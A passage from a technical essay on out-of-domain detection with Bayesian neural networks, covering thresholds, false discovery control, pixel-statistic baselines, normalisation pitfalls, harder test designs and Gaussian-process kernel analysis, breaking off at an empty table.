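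The threshold used to compute FPR95 doesn't solve this problem, because finding it requires scores for out-of-domain images, which are available in a benchmark but generally not to a user.

Calibrating on examples of what the detector should catch can limit misses. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls the miss rate of a camera-based alarm this way, where the target is known in advance. Calibrating a digit network on images of garments would limit the share of similar garments it misses, but would not guarantee any limit on the share of letters it misses.

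### A 95% cut for every network

Hubin and Storvik's doubt option uses a 95% threshold for every network, without calibration. The table shows how many of 10,000 test images each network answered, with ten samples per image and the median taken over ten training runs. All the images are in-domain, so the networks tested on clothing were also trained on clothing. Only the latent binary BNN's results differ between Hubin and Storvik's 2019 preprint and their 2024 journal version, so it has a row for each.

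| Network | Digits answered | Accuracy on those | Garments answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent binary, 2019 | 7,064 | 99.9% | 4,097 | 99.6% |
| Latent binary, 2024 | 8,322 | 99.9% | 4,946 | 99.5% |
| Dense, Gaussian prior | 8,477 | 99.9% | 5,089 | 99.7% |
| Dense, mixture prior | 8,329 | 99.9% | 5,151 | 99.6% |
| Concrete dropout | 9,581 | 99.5% | 8,825 | 94.2% |
| Horseshoe | 3 | 100% | 181 | 100% |

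If we used the 95% cut as an out-of-domain detector, its false alarm rate on digits would be 29% for the 2019 latent binary BNN, 4% for Concrete dropout and almost 100% for the horseshoe network. All three labelled between 96.7% and 98.4% of digits correctly when they had to label every one, so accuracy doesn't explain the gap.

Concrete dropout gave more answers than the 2019 latent binary BNN but also made more mistakes, about 48 compared with 7 on digits and about 510 compared with about 16 on garments. If its probabilities were reliable, answers with a probability above 95% would be correct more than 95% of the time. On garments they were correct 94.2% of the time, so the network was overconfident. The horseshoe network was underconfident.

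The number of digits answered can also change a lot for the same kind of network. In 2019, Hubin and Storvik trained the weights of the latent binary BNN for another 50 passes while keeping the switch probabilities fixed. This raised the number from 7,064 to 8,366, slightly more than the 2024 version answered without the extra training.

The ranking of the networks by how often they answer can also change with the dataset. On images, Concrete dropout answered far more often than the other networks. The journal version adds PHONEME, a dataset of five speech sounds with 1,000 test recordings, on which the latent binary BNN answered 690 times, Concrete dropout 187 times and the horseshoe network 19 times.

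Hubin and Storvik suggest that the threshold may need calibrating for each method. One way is to set it so that 95% of held-out digits have a predictive probability above it. The threshold would then be well below 0.95 for the horseshoe network and slightly above 0.95 for Concrete dropout, but both methods would decline to classify about 5% of new digits.

### Three reasons for low confidence

An image can fall below the threshold because it is out-of-domain, because it is an ambiguous digit, or because the network is unsure about every image. The doubt option gives no label in all three cases, but each needs a different response. An out-of-domain image, such as a garment, should be rejected. An ambiguous digit needs a person to read it. A network that is always unsure needs a different threshold or more training.

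General uncertainty is the easiest problem to recognise because it shows up on held-out digits, before the network is tested on garment images. Calibration corrects for it by comparing the network's confidence on each new image with its usual confidence. Calibration can't help if the network is as unsure about digits as it is about garments.

Calibration doesn't distinguish ambiguous digits from garments either. The 5% limit applies to digits as a whole, so the false alarms can fall mostly on the ambiguous ones. Suppose 4% of the calibration digits are ambiguous, and the detector flags all of these and about 1% of the clear ones, for a total of about 5%. If 20% of the digits from a new group of writers are ambiguous, the false alarm rate rises to about 21%, even with no out-of-domain images. The guarantee no longer applies, because the new digits are not exchangeable with the calibration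 digits. Using mutual information as the score may reduce this problem.

### When out-of-domain images are rare

Benchmarks often use equal numbers of in-domain and out-of-domain images, but in practice out-of-domain images may be rare. Suppose a batch of 10,000 images contains 9,900 digits and 100 garments, and the detector catches 95 of the garments. The table shows what happens at two FPR95 values from Raina and Schmah's BNN trained on 5,000 digits:

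| Score | FPR95 | Garments flagged | Digits flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 21.4% | 95 | 2,119 | 4% |
| Maximum expected logit | 7.7% | 95 | 762 | 11% |

In general, if a share π of the images is out-of-domain, the detection rate is T and the false alarm rate is F, then:

share of flags that are correct = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

With equal numbers of digits and garments, 82% and 93% of the images flagged by the same two scores would be garments. The detector is no worse in the batch of 10,000, but that batch has 99 digits for every garment, so even a small error rate on digits produces more false flags than correct ones.

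Only 4% of the flags from predictive entropy and 11% of those from the maximum expected logit are correct, so both are a poor basis for rejecting images automatically. With predictive entropy, the system would discard 2,119 usable digits to remove 95 garments. The flags can still save a human reviewer a lot of work. At ten seconds per image, checking all 10,000 would take about 28 hours, while checking only the flagged ones would take about 6 hours with predictive entropy and 2.4 hours with the maximum expected logit. With either score, five garments would remain unflagged.

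With predictive entropy, the reviewer would see about 23 images for each garment found, compared with about 9 for the maximum expected logit. A reviewer who sees so many false alarms may start dismissing flags without looking properly. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% while the detector still caught 95 garments.

### Limiting the share of wrong flags

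The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are wrong, which is often closer to what a reviewer cares about than the share of digits flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits it for a batch of m images:

1. Compute a p-value for each image and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Flag the k images with the smallest p-values.

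With α = 0.1, at most 10% of the flags are wrong on average. Bates and colleagues proved that this holds for conformal p-values, even though they all depend on the same calibration set. The threshold depends on the whole batch, so the same image with the same p-value may be flagged in one batch but not in another.

A detector that never flags anything also satisfies this guarantee. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) studies when the procedure finds anything. The size of the calibration set is one limit, because with n calibration images no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 calibration images, a batch of 1,000 and α = 0.1, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, but flagging a single image would require one of 0.0001 or less. The procedure must therefore flag at least ten images or none. If the score separates anomalies perfectly, the procedure finds all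 of them when the batch contains ten, but only 3.1% on average when it contains five, because at least five ordinary images would also have to get very small p-values by chance.

A larger calibration set removes that limit but doesn't improve the score. To catch 95 of the 100 garments in that batch with only 10% of flags wrong, the detector can raise only about 10 false alarms among the 9,900 digits, a rate of 0.1%. The better of the two FPR95 values above is more than 70 times higher. AUROC is also a poor guide to performance at such low false-alarm rates. In Hennhöfer and Preisach's simulations, scores with the same AUROC could differ by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies found.

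The false discovery rate is an average, so the share of wrong flags in a particular batch can be higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the share itself.

### Estimating misses with human review

Checking only the flagged images reveals false alarms but not misses. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) therefore has people label every flagged image and a small random share of the rest. Because each image's probability of being checked is known, the system can compute an unbiased estimate of the share of out-of-domain images it accepts. It then adjusts the threshold using an upper confidence bound on that share, in case the estimate is too low.

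This can take a long time when misses are rare. With predictive entropy, the batch above leaves 5 garments among about 7,800 unflagged images. A reviewer who labels a random 1% of those, about 78 images per batch, would find a missed garment about once every 20 batches.

*ASAT* (2025) updates the scoring function as well as the threshold, and its guarantee on the error rate holds throughout deployment. The guarantee requires that the human labels are correct and that the distribution of images stays the same. One proposed extension would detect a change in the distribution and restart the procedure.

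## Testing beyond one pair of datasets

Digits and garments differ in many ways besides their labels, so a high AUROC on this pair could come from something as simple as brightness. One way to check is to compare the BNN with a simple detector that uses no neural network. If that detector does nearly as well, the experiment gives little reason to expect the BNN to work on images that look more like its training set.

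### What simple pixel statistics can do

On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the average pixel value is 0.131 in MNIST and 0.286 in FashionMNIST. *Bayesian Autoencoders* (2021) points out that MNIST images also have a larger share of black pixels. Someone using a network trained on MNIST could therefore detect many FashionMNIST images by flagging any image that is too bright. This would miss some sandals, which leave much of the image black.

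Work on generative models, which estimate the probability of an image instead of its label, suggests that a model's output can depend strongly on simple statistics such as the share of black pixels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that a model trained on clothing gave digits a higher likelihood than clothing. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), the images with the highest likelihoods were mostly sandals in FashionMNIST and 1s in MNIST, which both have large black areas. *Bayesian Autoencoders* reported correlations of 0.81 and 0.87 between the share of black pixels and two versions of the likelihood.

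*Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) lists an AUROC of 0.089 for likelihood when FashionMNIST is in-domain and MNIST is out-of-domain. Reversing the sign of the score would give 0.911, about the same as the 0.907 of Immer and colleagues' linearised fully connected network with the same in-domain and out-of-domain datasets. Likelihood depends on more than the number of black pixels, so 0.911 is only a rough guide to what counting them would achieve. But it suggests that a detector could reach an AUROC of about 0.9 on this pair without recognising any shapes.

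*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) calls FashionMNIST against MNIST a "notably difficult" pair. The pair is difficult for methods that treat high likelihood as a sign of familiarity, but this doesn't mean the images are hard to tell apart. Still, there is some evidence that the datasets overlap. *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (2024) reduced each image to two numbers with a standard compression method and found considerable overlap.

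Swapping the datasets doesn't rule out a brightness effect. If the garment is brighter in 90% of image pairs containing one garment and one digit, a detector based on brightness alone has an AUROC of 0.9 in both directions, provided it flags brighter images when digits are in-domain and darker images when garments are.

Benchmarks with colour photographs can have the same weakness. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) tested a detector that models only the colours of individual pixels, with CIFAR-10 as the in-domain set. Its average precision, a summary of how many flags are correct as the threshold varies, was 97% on cropped TinyImageNet photographs and 99% on resized ones. Average precision fell to 11% when the out-of-domain images came from a CIFAR-10 class left out of training. Guessing would score about 10% if that class made up a tenth of the test images.

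Faulty image processing makes some out-of-domain datasets easy to detect. *CSI* (2020) found that widely used resized versions of two photograph collections contained artificial noise, so a simple measure of smoothness could identify them as out-of-domain. The measure did not identify corrected versions of the same collections.

A detector's score can also depend on a simple image statistic within its own domain. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) compared detection scores for CIFAR-10 test images with each image's compressed file size. Every score except the one the paper proposes depended strongly on file size. For a digit network, an easy version of this check is to compare entropy with the number of lit pixels in ordinary digits. If entropy rises with that number, the network may detect garments partly because they have more lit pixels.

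### How pixel normalisation changes the test

Many programs rescale pixels before training by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The usual constants are 0.1307 and 0.3081 for MNIST, and 0.2860 and 0.3530 for FashionMNIST. The choice changes what the network receives:

| Pixel | Unscaled | MNIST constants | FashionMNIST constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | −0.42 | −0.81 |
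| White | 1 | 2.82 | 2.02 |

Suppose a researcher trains on digits with the MNIST constants but loads the garments with the FashionMNIST constants. The different constants could affect detection regardless of what the images show. Every black background pixel in a garment image has a value of −0.81, lower than any value in the training data, which could make garments easier to detect. But the rescaling also gives garments the same average brightness and spread as digits, which could make them harder to detect.

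Users of a deployed network would not know which dataset an image came from, so a fair test normalizes every image with the constants from the training set. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* does this. It also avoids rescaling with averages from the test batch, because a user is unlikely to receive a batch made up entirely of out-of-domain images.

*Don't Push the Button!* (2024) uses artificial data to demonstrate the danger. It shifts all the features in the test set, then normalises them in two ways. Normalising with information from the test set compensated for the shift and made the classifier's performance look stable. In a detection experiment, the same mistake could remove the difference the detector is supposed to find.

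Normalisation also affects the opening section's argument about MNIST's black margin. Weights attached to the margin have no effect on the likelihood only if black pixels are 0. With the MNIST constants, black pixels become −0.42, so the margin weights together add a constant to the hidden unit's input, like an extra bias. The training data constrain only the sum of these weights, so mean-field inference makes each weight's distribution too narrow, as with the two neighbouring pixels discussed earlier.

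If h_b is the curvature of the negative log-likelihood with respect to the unit's bias and c is the value of a black pixel, the fitted variance of a margin weight is:

σ² = 1 / (1/s² + c²h_b)

With a prior standard deviation s of 1 and h_b = 1,000, σ is 1 for unscaled pixels and 0.07 for normalised ones. A white garment pixel in the margin then adds a variation of 1 if pixels are unscaled and 0.21 if they are normalised. Two researchers using the same network, prior and images could therefore get different amounts of disagreement on garments if only one of them normalises the pixels.

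### A ladder of harder tests

A better experiment adds out-of-domain images that share more with the training set. For a digit network, the options include:

| Test images | What they share with training digits | What the test probes |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | Image size | Confidence on images with no shapes |
| Garments | Image size and black background | Confidence on new shapes with different brightness |
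| Other alphabets | Strokes on a black background | Confidence on new shapes drawn in a familiar way |
| Rotated digits | Everything except the angle | Whether uncertainty rises as accuracy falls |
| A digit left out of training | Writers, pens and image processing | Whether a new class is enough to raise uncertainty |

The test should include white noise, in which every pixel has a random brightness, because a BNN can still make consistent predictions on these images even though they look nothing like digits. In a forum post titled *TyXe BNN predicts white noise with high certainty*, a user describes a BNN with about 92% accuracy on MNIST. The user drew 20 predictions per noise image, and in the results shown, 90% of the votes went to the digit 3. Each vote records only a sampled network's top choice, so the networks may have preferred 3 only slightly. This is anecdotal evidence from one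 network.

Passing a test on a thousand noise images may be little more informative than passing a test on one. The images differ from pixel to pixel but look much the same on average in every region, so a network may respond to all of them alike.

Images of letters and other characters add variety to the tests. *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (2022) uses Omniglot and notMNIST, and also shrinks CIFAR-10 photographs to 28 by 28 pixels and removes their colour. Perfect detection isn't always a sensible goal with letters, since a capital I in notMNIST can look exactly like a 1.

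Japanese characters can be hard for a network trained on clothing images to detect as out-of-domain. In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), the best uncertainty score for a network trained on FashionMNIST had an AUROC of only 0.735 on KMNIST. The score sums epistemic uncertainty over the classes, and its mean was 6.4 times as high on the characters as on the clothing. A minority of very high scores can raise a mean this way without making the typical character stand out. The scores for single classes had lower AUROCs than the total, from 0.537 for ankle boots to 0.683 for bags.

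Rotation requires a different way of scoring, because whether an image should be flagged depends on the angle and the digit. A 3 tilted by 10 degrees is still easy to recognize. Turned upside down, a 0 hardly changes, but a 6 looks like a 9. A better test is to plot accuracy and uncertainty at each angle and check that uncertainty rises where accuracy falls.

*Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee, 2020) gives an example where this fails. Although the classifier's training had included random rotations, it recognised a photograph of a dog only up to a rotation of 30 degrees, with nearly 100% confidence, and got it wrong at every larger angle. It classified the dog as a cat at 40 degrees and as a car at 80 degrees, both with very high confidence.

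### Leaving out a digit

Leaving one digit out of training removes most of the shortcuts. The same people wrote the left-out digits and the same software processed them, so they differ little from the training digits in brightness and background. The network has to be uncertain based on shape alone.

Jospin and colleagues ran this test with the digit 5. They trained an ensemble of BNNs on the other nine digits by mean-field variational inference, then tested it on one of those nine digits, on 5s and on white noise. Their code, *Bayesian MNIST*, trains ten BNNs. On each of 50 passes, it picks one of the ten at random, draws new weights and makes a prediction for every image. The noise test uses 1,000 images.

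The ensemble was confident and correct on the familiar digit. It matched the 5s to digits with similar shapes, but with low average probabilities and much more variation between passes. On noise, it gave all digits about the same average probability. Jospin and colleagues report these results as bar charts. Judging by their scales, the largest standard deviation of any class probability was a little under 0.1 for the familiar digit, roughly 0.3 for the 5s and roughly 0.15 for noise.

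This is encouraging, since the 5s came from the same source as the training digits. But the charts average over all the images in each group, so they don't show how many 5s got a confident wrong label. An AUROC for the 5s against the other nine digits would show this. The test also doesn't isolate what the BNNs contributed, because ten ordinary networks might have disagreed on the 5s too. In Laurent and colleagues' experiment, most of the disagreement came from using ten mean-field networks instead of one.

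The published code normalises the digits but not the noise, whose values stay between 0 and 1. For a network trained on normalised digits, these values correspond to brightnesses between 0.13 and 0.44 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). The network therefore received a grey pattern with less than a third of the full contrast. The ensemble might respond differently to full-contrast noise.

Which classes are left out also determines how hard the test is. *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (2021) left all three shoe classes out of FashionMNIST so that the network would learn nothing about shoes. Leaving out only sneakers would be harder, because a network trained on ankle boots could plausibly classify sneakers as ankle boots.

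Mitros and Mac Namee (2019), in *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation*, left out five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and in a collection of house-number photographs. They compared the distribution of entropy on familiar and unfamiliar classes using a symmetric version of the KL divergence. A higher value means the two distributions differ more:

| Network and training set | Ordinary | Dropout | SWAG |
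|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 2.95 | 3.85 | 2.38 |
| PreResNet164, CIFAR-10 | 4.24 | 2.88 | 1.81 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.18 | 2.93 | 2.78 |
| VGG16, house numbers | 5.64 | 6.27 | 5.06 |
| PreResNet164, house numbers | 3.38 | 2.71 | 3.34 |
| WideResNet, house numbers | 3.05 | 3.00 | 3.65 |

Mitros and Mac Namee say that the results are not clear cut but favor Bayesian networks overall. Their table gives weak support for that, because the Bayesian version beat its ordinary counterpart in only 5 of the 12 comparisons. Their measure also ignores the direction of the difference in confidence, so a network that was much more confident on unfamiliar classes than on familiar ones would get a high value too.

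### Larger images and networks

Methods that work on MNIST don't always work at larger scale. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared several methods on image, text and advertising data. Variational inference looked promising on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but was hard to get working on larger datasets such as ImageNet. Ensembles of ordinary networks did best on most measures.

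A year later, Mitros and colleagues got more favourable results for Bayesian methods with WideResNet, a large image classifier. They trained it on four datasets in turn and tested each version on three others. These are some of the AUROCs, with entropy as the score:

| Training set | Out-of-domain set | Ordinary | Dropout | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.863 | 0.899 | 0.919 |
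| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.897 | 0.963 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.783 | 0.807 | 0.849 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.815 | 0.856 | 0.942 |
| FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.946 | 0.961 | 0.943 |

Dropout and SWAG each beat the ordinary network in 11 of the 12 comparisons. SWAG's average gain was 6.6%, compared with 2.8% for dropout. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were hard to separate with all three methods, and Mitros and colleagues point out that some of the two datasets' classes overlap. The experiment didn't include an ensemble of ordinary networks, which is often the strongest competitor.

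*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares ensembles of ordinary networks with ensembles of the same number of BNNs. In small ensembles, the BNNs did better at detecting out-of-domain data and at predicting on in-domain data. With 10 or 20 members, they were still better at detection, but their in-domain predictions were worse than those of the ordinary ensembles. The best method for approximating the posterior depended on the dataset and the model. On QM9, a dataset of small molecules, one kind of ordinary ensemble beat the ensemble of BNNs that used SWAG.

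So the Bayesian part can improve an ensemble's out-of-domain detection, but it may reduce in-domain performance somewhat. Raina and Schmah found a much smaller Bayesian gain on CIFAR-10 than on digits, which is another reason not to assume that an MNIST result will carry over to other datasets.

Ordinary networks have also become better at detecting out-of-domain images. Post-hoc scores, which are computed from an already trained network, now include measures based on its logits and internal features. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, features from strong pretrained networks can greatly improve these scores, particularly when the out-of-domain images resemble the training set. A BNN trained from scratch should therefore be compared with a pretrained network as well as an ordinary network with the same architecture.

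Similar-looking classes are difficult for ordinary networks too. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) describes detecting them as an unsolved problem for all methods that modify training. Relying on small benchmarks can also lead to the wrong design choice. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), fully normalising a network's internal features improved several detectors on CIFAR-10 but made them substantially worse on ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes of more complex photographs.

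Large benchmarks can mix changes in appearance with new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) assembled 31,807 photographs from 637 new classes that closely resemble those in ImageNet. Modern detectors responded more strongly to familiar classes in an unfamiliar style than to these new classes. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich left the network's label unchanged but moved the image's rank by nearly 40% under two detectors. Such a detector might flag a typed 7 but accept an unfamiliar handwritten character.

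### Deliberately altered images

The tests so far don't include images made to fool the detector. An adversarial image is one altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network misclassifies it. The person who alters it can look for cases where the network fails, so low false alarm and miss rates on ordinary images, such as garments, are weak evidence that the detector will work on adversarial ones.

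Mitros and colleagues tested whether entropy could separate altered CIFAR-10 photographs from unaltered ones:

| Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 1.2% | 0.137 |
| Dropout | 96.2% | 1.9% | 0.365 |
| SWAG | 96.5% | 0.6% | 0.738 |

Bayesian averaging did not prevent altered images from being mislabeled. The ordinary network and dropout were also more confident on altered images than on unaltered ones, so their entropy was higher for the unaltered images, the reverse of what detection requires. SWAG did better, but with an AUROC of 0.738 it still misses many altered images.

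Some defences made the altered images much easier to detect. One raised the AUROC to at least 0.989 for all three networks, so the improvement didn't depend on using a BNN. The same defence left accuracy on altered images at 11% or less. Another defence reduced SWAG's AUROC to 0.483. Mitros and colleagues conclude that BNNs can't handle adversarial images, although they detect out-of-domain images better than ordinary networks do.

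Even SWAG's result may be optimistic, because the images in this experiment were designed only to cause a wrong label. Someone who knew that a detector used entropy could try to cause a wrong label while also keeping entropy low.

### A checklist for a fair test

A test of a BNN detector on small images should meet six conditions:

1. **Test both directions.** *The Effect of Optimization Methods on the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Approaches* (2020) trains one network on MNIST and another on FashionMNIST, and tests each on the other dataset, Omniglot and two kinds of noise. Report each result separately, because an average can hide a failure in one direction.

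2. **Use several out-of-domain datasets.** At least one should share the training set's background and style, and one should be a left-out class. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tests a FashionMNIST ensemble on both MNIST and KMNIST.

3. **Repeat the training.** *Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) lists an AUROC of 0.955 for DUQ, a non-Bayesian detector, on FashionMNIST against MNIST. When *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) ran DUQ again, the result was 0.862, with a reported spread of 0.035. A difference of 0.02 between two methods means little if each was trained once.

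4. **Include an ordinary network of equal accuracy.** Give it the same training images and the same effort in choosing its settings. If the BNN uses several independently trained networks, compare it with an ordinary ensemble of the same size.

5. **Include a trivial baseline.** Average brightness, the share of lit pixels and compressed file size are all quick to compute. Score each image by how far its value lies from the training average in either direction. That way, nobody has to look at the out-of-domain images to decide whether a high or low value is suspicious.

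6. **Don't tune on the out-of-domain test data.** This applies to the prior, the architecture, the score, the number of training passes and the normalisation constants. If a method needs out-of-domain examples for tuning, take them from a dataset that plays no part in the final test. A researcher who tries five scores on FashionMNIST and reports the best one has tuned on FashionMNIST, even if the network never trained on a garment.

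## When uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs and when it does not

BNN detectors do well on some unfamiliar images and badly on others, and Bayes' theorem alone doesn't explain the difference. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning) argues that Bayesian inference has no intrinsic connection to out-of-domain detection. Networks sampled from the posterior disagree about an unfamiliar image only if the prior allows functions that differ on it and the training data don't rule those functions out.

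The simplest example has only two candidate functions, g and h, which give different answers for every possible input. Once training data generated by g have ruled out h, the posterior puts all its probability on g, and no epistemic uncertainty remains for any input, however far it is from the data. Even exact inference therefore can't flag out-of-domain inputs in this example.

A neural network can represent many functions that fit the training data. Detection also requires those functions to agree on in-domain inputs and disagree on others, which Bayes' theorem doesn't guarantee. Researchers often use out-of-domain detection to compare approximate posteriors, but D'Angelo and Henning argue that a high AUROC doesn't show that an approximation is close to the exact posterior if nobody knows how well the exact posterior would detect out-of-domain inputs.

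### Infinitely wide networks

Poor detection could come from the posterior itself or from a poor approximation to it. To separate the two, D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks, which allow exact inference. In a network with H hidden units and independent random weights, where the variance of the output weights shrinks in proportion to 1/H, the output for an image is a sum of H independent terms. By the central limit theorem, this sum approaches a normal distribution as H grows. The outputs for any finite set of images approach a joint normal distribution, so the infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process.

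If the average output is zero, a Gaussian process depends only on its kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs for x and x′ before training. In regression with normal noise of variance τ², the posterior also has an exact formula. After training on x₁, …, x_n, the variance of the function's value at a new input x* is:

Var(x*) = k(x*, x*) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x*) k(x*, xᵢ)

βᵢ(x*) = Σⱼ [(K + τ²I)⁻¹]ᵢⱼ k(x*, xⱼ)

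Here K contains the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the variance before training, and the second is how much the training data reduce it. The resulting variance measures how much the remaining functions differ at an input, so inputs with high variance are candidates for flagging.

### Why the kernel matters

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on distance:

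k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²))

The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. Every input has a prior variance of 1, which training data reduce only nearby. D'Angelo and Henning compare the second term of the variance formula to a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump at every training point and adds up the bumps to estimate how common an input is. The variance is then roughly a constant minus the density of the training data, so it is high where training data are sparse, as a detector needs it to be.

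Most modern networks use the ReLU activation function, max(0, z), which leads to a different kernel. For one hidden layer and inputs with d pixels:

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w² / 2π) √(k₀(x, x) k₀(x′, x′)) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

k₀(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x · x′) / d

Here σ_b² is the prior variance of the biases, σ_w² is the prior variance of the weights before the adjustment for width, and θ is the angle whose cosine is k₀(x, x′) / √(k₀(x, x) k₀(x′, x′)). The kernel depends on the norms of the inputs and the angle between them, not directly on the distance between them. The variance of the network's output before training therefore differs between inputs, so the comparison with a density estimate fails.

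A case with one training point at (1, 0) shows what can go wrong. The table leaves out biases and noise, sets ℓ to 1 and scales the ReLU kernel so that its variance at the training point was 1 before training:

| Test point | Distance from training point | Variance, RBF | Variance, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| (0, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.01 |

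With the ReLU kernel, the point (5, 0) is the farthest from the data but has no uncertainty, because it lies in the same direction as the training point. The point (0, 0.1) has almost none because it is close to the origin. For unscaled images, the origin is an all-black image, so a very dim picture would have low variance whatever it shows. Biases weaken these effects, but the variance still depends on the input vector's length and angle.

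### From infinite networks to digits

D'Angelo and Henning then checked whether finite networks behave the same way. They drew 20 training points from two clusters in a plane and fitted small networks by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to keep approximation error as small as possible. Even at moderate widths, the pattern of uncertainty resembled that of the infinite network with the same activation function.

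A harder dataset had 50 training points on two concentric rings. A useful detector should be uncertain in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings. Uncertainty was high in these regions with the RBF kernel and with a network built from RBF units, but not with networks of ReLU units. These problems have two inputs, and Henning and colleagues acknowledge in their earlier workshop paper that their evidence is limited to such low-dimensional cases.

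The later paper adds a test on images, training on 1,000 MNIST images from one of five pairs of digits at a time (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), with the labels −1 and 1 so that exact regression is possible. With an infinitely wide ReLU network, the most uncertain test digit had a much higher standard deviation than the least uncertain FashionMNIST image.

Those are the two most extreme images, so they don't show how often a garment looks more familiar than a digit. The AUROCs in the paper's supplement do. The table gives averages over the five pairs, with the other eight digits as a second out-of-domain set:

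| Kernel | Accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, ℓ = 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, ℓ = 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, ℓ = 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU network gave a garment lower uncertainty than a digit in only about one of 200 comparisons. It detected clothing better than all three RBF kernels, even though the RBF kernel has the better theoretical justification.

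D'Angelo and Henning attribute this partly to Euclidean distance, a poor measure of whether two images look alike. Changing 25 pixels from black to white moves an image a distance of 5. With a length scale of ℓ = 1, the kernel value at that distance is about 0.000004, so a new digit that differs this much from every training digit looks as unfamiliar as a garment. With ℓ = 10, the value is 0.88, but some garments then look familiar too. With 1,000 training images, they found no length scale that avoided both problems.

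Brightness may explain much of the ReLU network's success. The usual pixel means and standard deviations give an average squared pixel value of 0.112 for MNIST and 0.206 for FashionMNIST. Without biases, the ReLU kernel's prior variance is proportional to this value, so it is about 1.8 times as large for a typical garment as for a typical digit. The AUROC was much lower on the other eight digits, which are about as bright as the training digits. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

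D'Angelo and Henning also suggest testing a detector by generating inputs with low uncertainty and checking whether they resemble the training data. In flat slices through image space, the least uncertain images for the ReLU network barely looked like digits. A test on FashionMNIST can't reveal this weakness because it includes only images of clothing.

### A prior that generalises well can detect badly

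Prior knowledge can improve predictions and make detection worse. D'Angelo and Henning sampled 35 noisy training points from a sine wave over about two periods and fitted them with two Gaussian processes. One used an RBF kernel, and the other used a periodic kernel, which in its usual form is:

k(x, x′) = exp(−2 sin²(π|x − x′| / p) / ℓ²)

The periodic kernel equals 1 whenever x and x′ are a whole number of periods p apart. A point 100 periods from the data therefore has the same variance as the matching point inside the training range, so the variance does not identify it as unfamiliar. With the RBF kernel, the variance instead returns to its prior value away from the data.

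On held-out test points, the mean squared error was 0.014 for the periodic kernel and 0.029 for the RBF kernel. The reported spreads are wide, at 0.008 and 0.016, but the periodic kernel also gave the training data a higher probability. It did better because it excluded functions that don't repeat, which would have given differing predictions outside the training range.

If the true function in the example is periodic, the periodic model's predictions far from the training data are accurate, and a user who only wants to avoid wrong answers has no reason to reject them. The low uncertainty is then a fault only if the goal is to detect inputs from a new source.

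Li and colleagues describe the same conflict in image classifiers. The structure of convolutional networks helps them give the same answer when an object moves within the image. This improves accuracy, but their predictions should therefore change little when a covariate shift, such as a new camera position, moves every object. The conflict is less direct when a digit network is shown a garment, because recognising digits in different positions does not require a confident answer on a shoe. A prior that favours simple features such as strokes might still produce one.

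### Pixels that are always black in training

If Bayesian inference doesn't inherently detect out-of-domain images, something else must explain why it does so on this pair of datasets. One possible explanation is MNIST's black margin, described in the opening section, where some pixels are zero in every training image. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, prove that a weight attached to such a pixel keeps its prior distribution if the prior makes it independent of the other weights. Ordinary training with weight decay instead pushes the weight to zero.

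They call this a danger because it makes BNNs less accurate on altered digits. The table shows accuracy for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units:

| Test digits | Ordinary network | Mean-field | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
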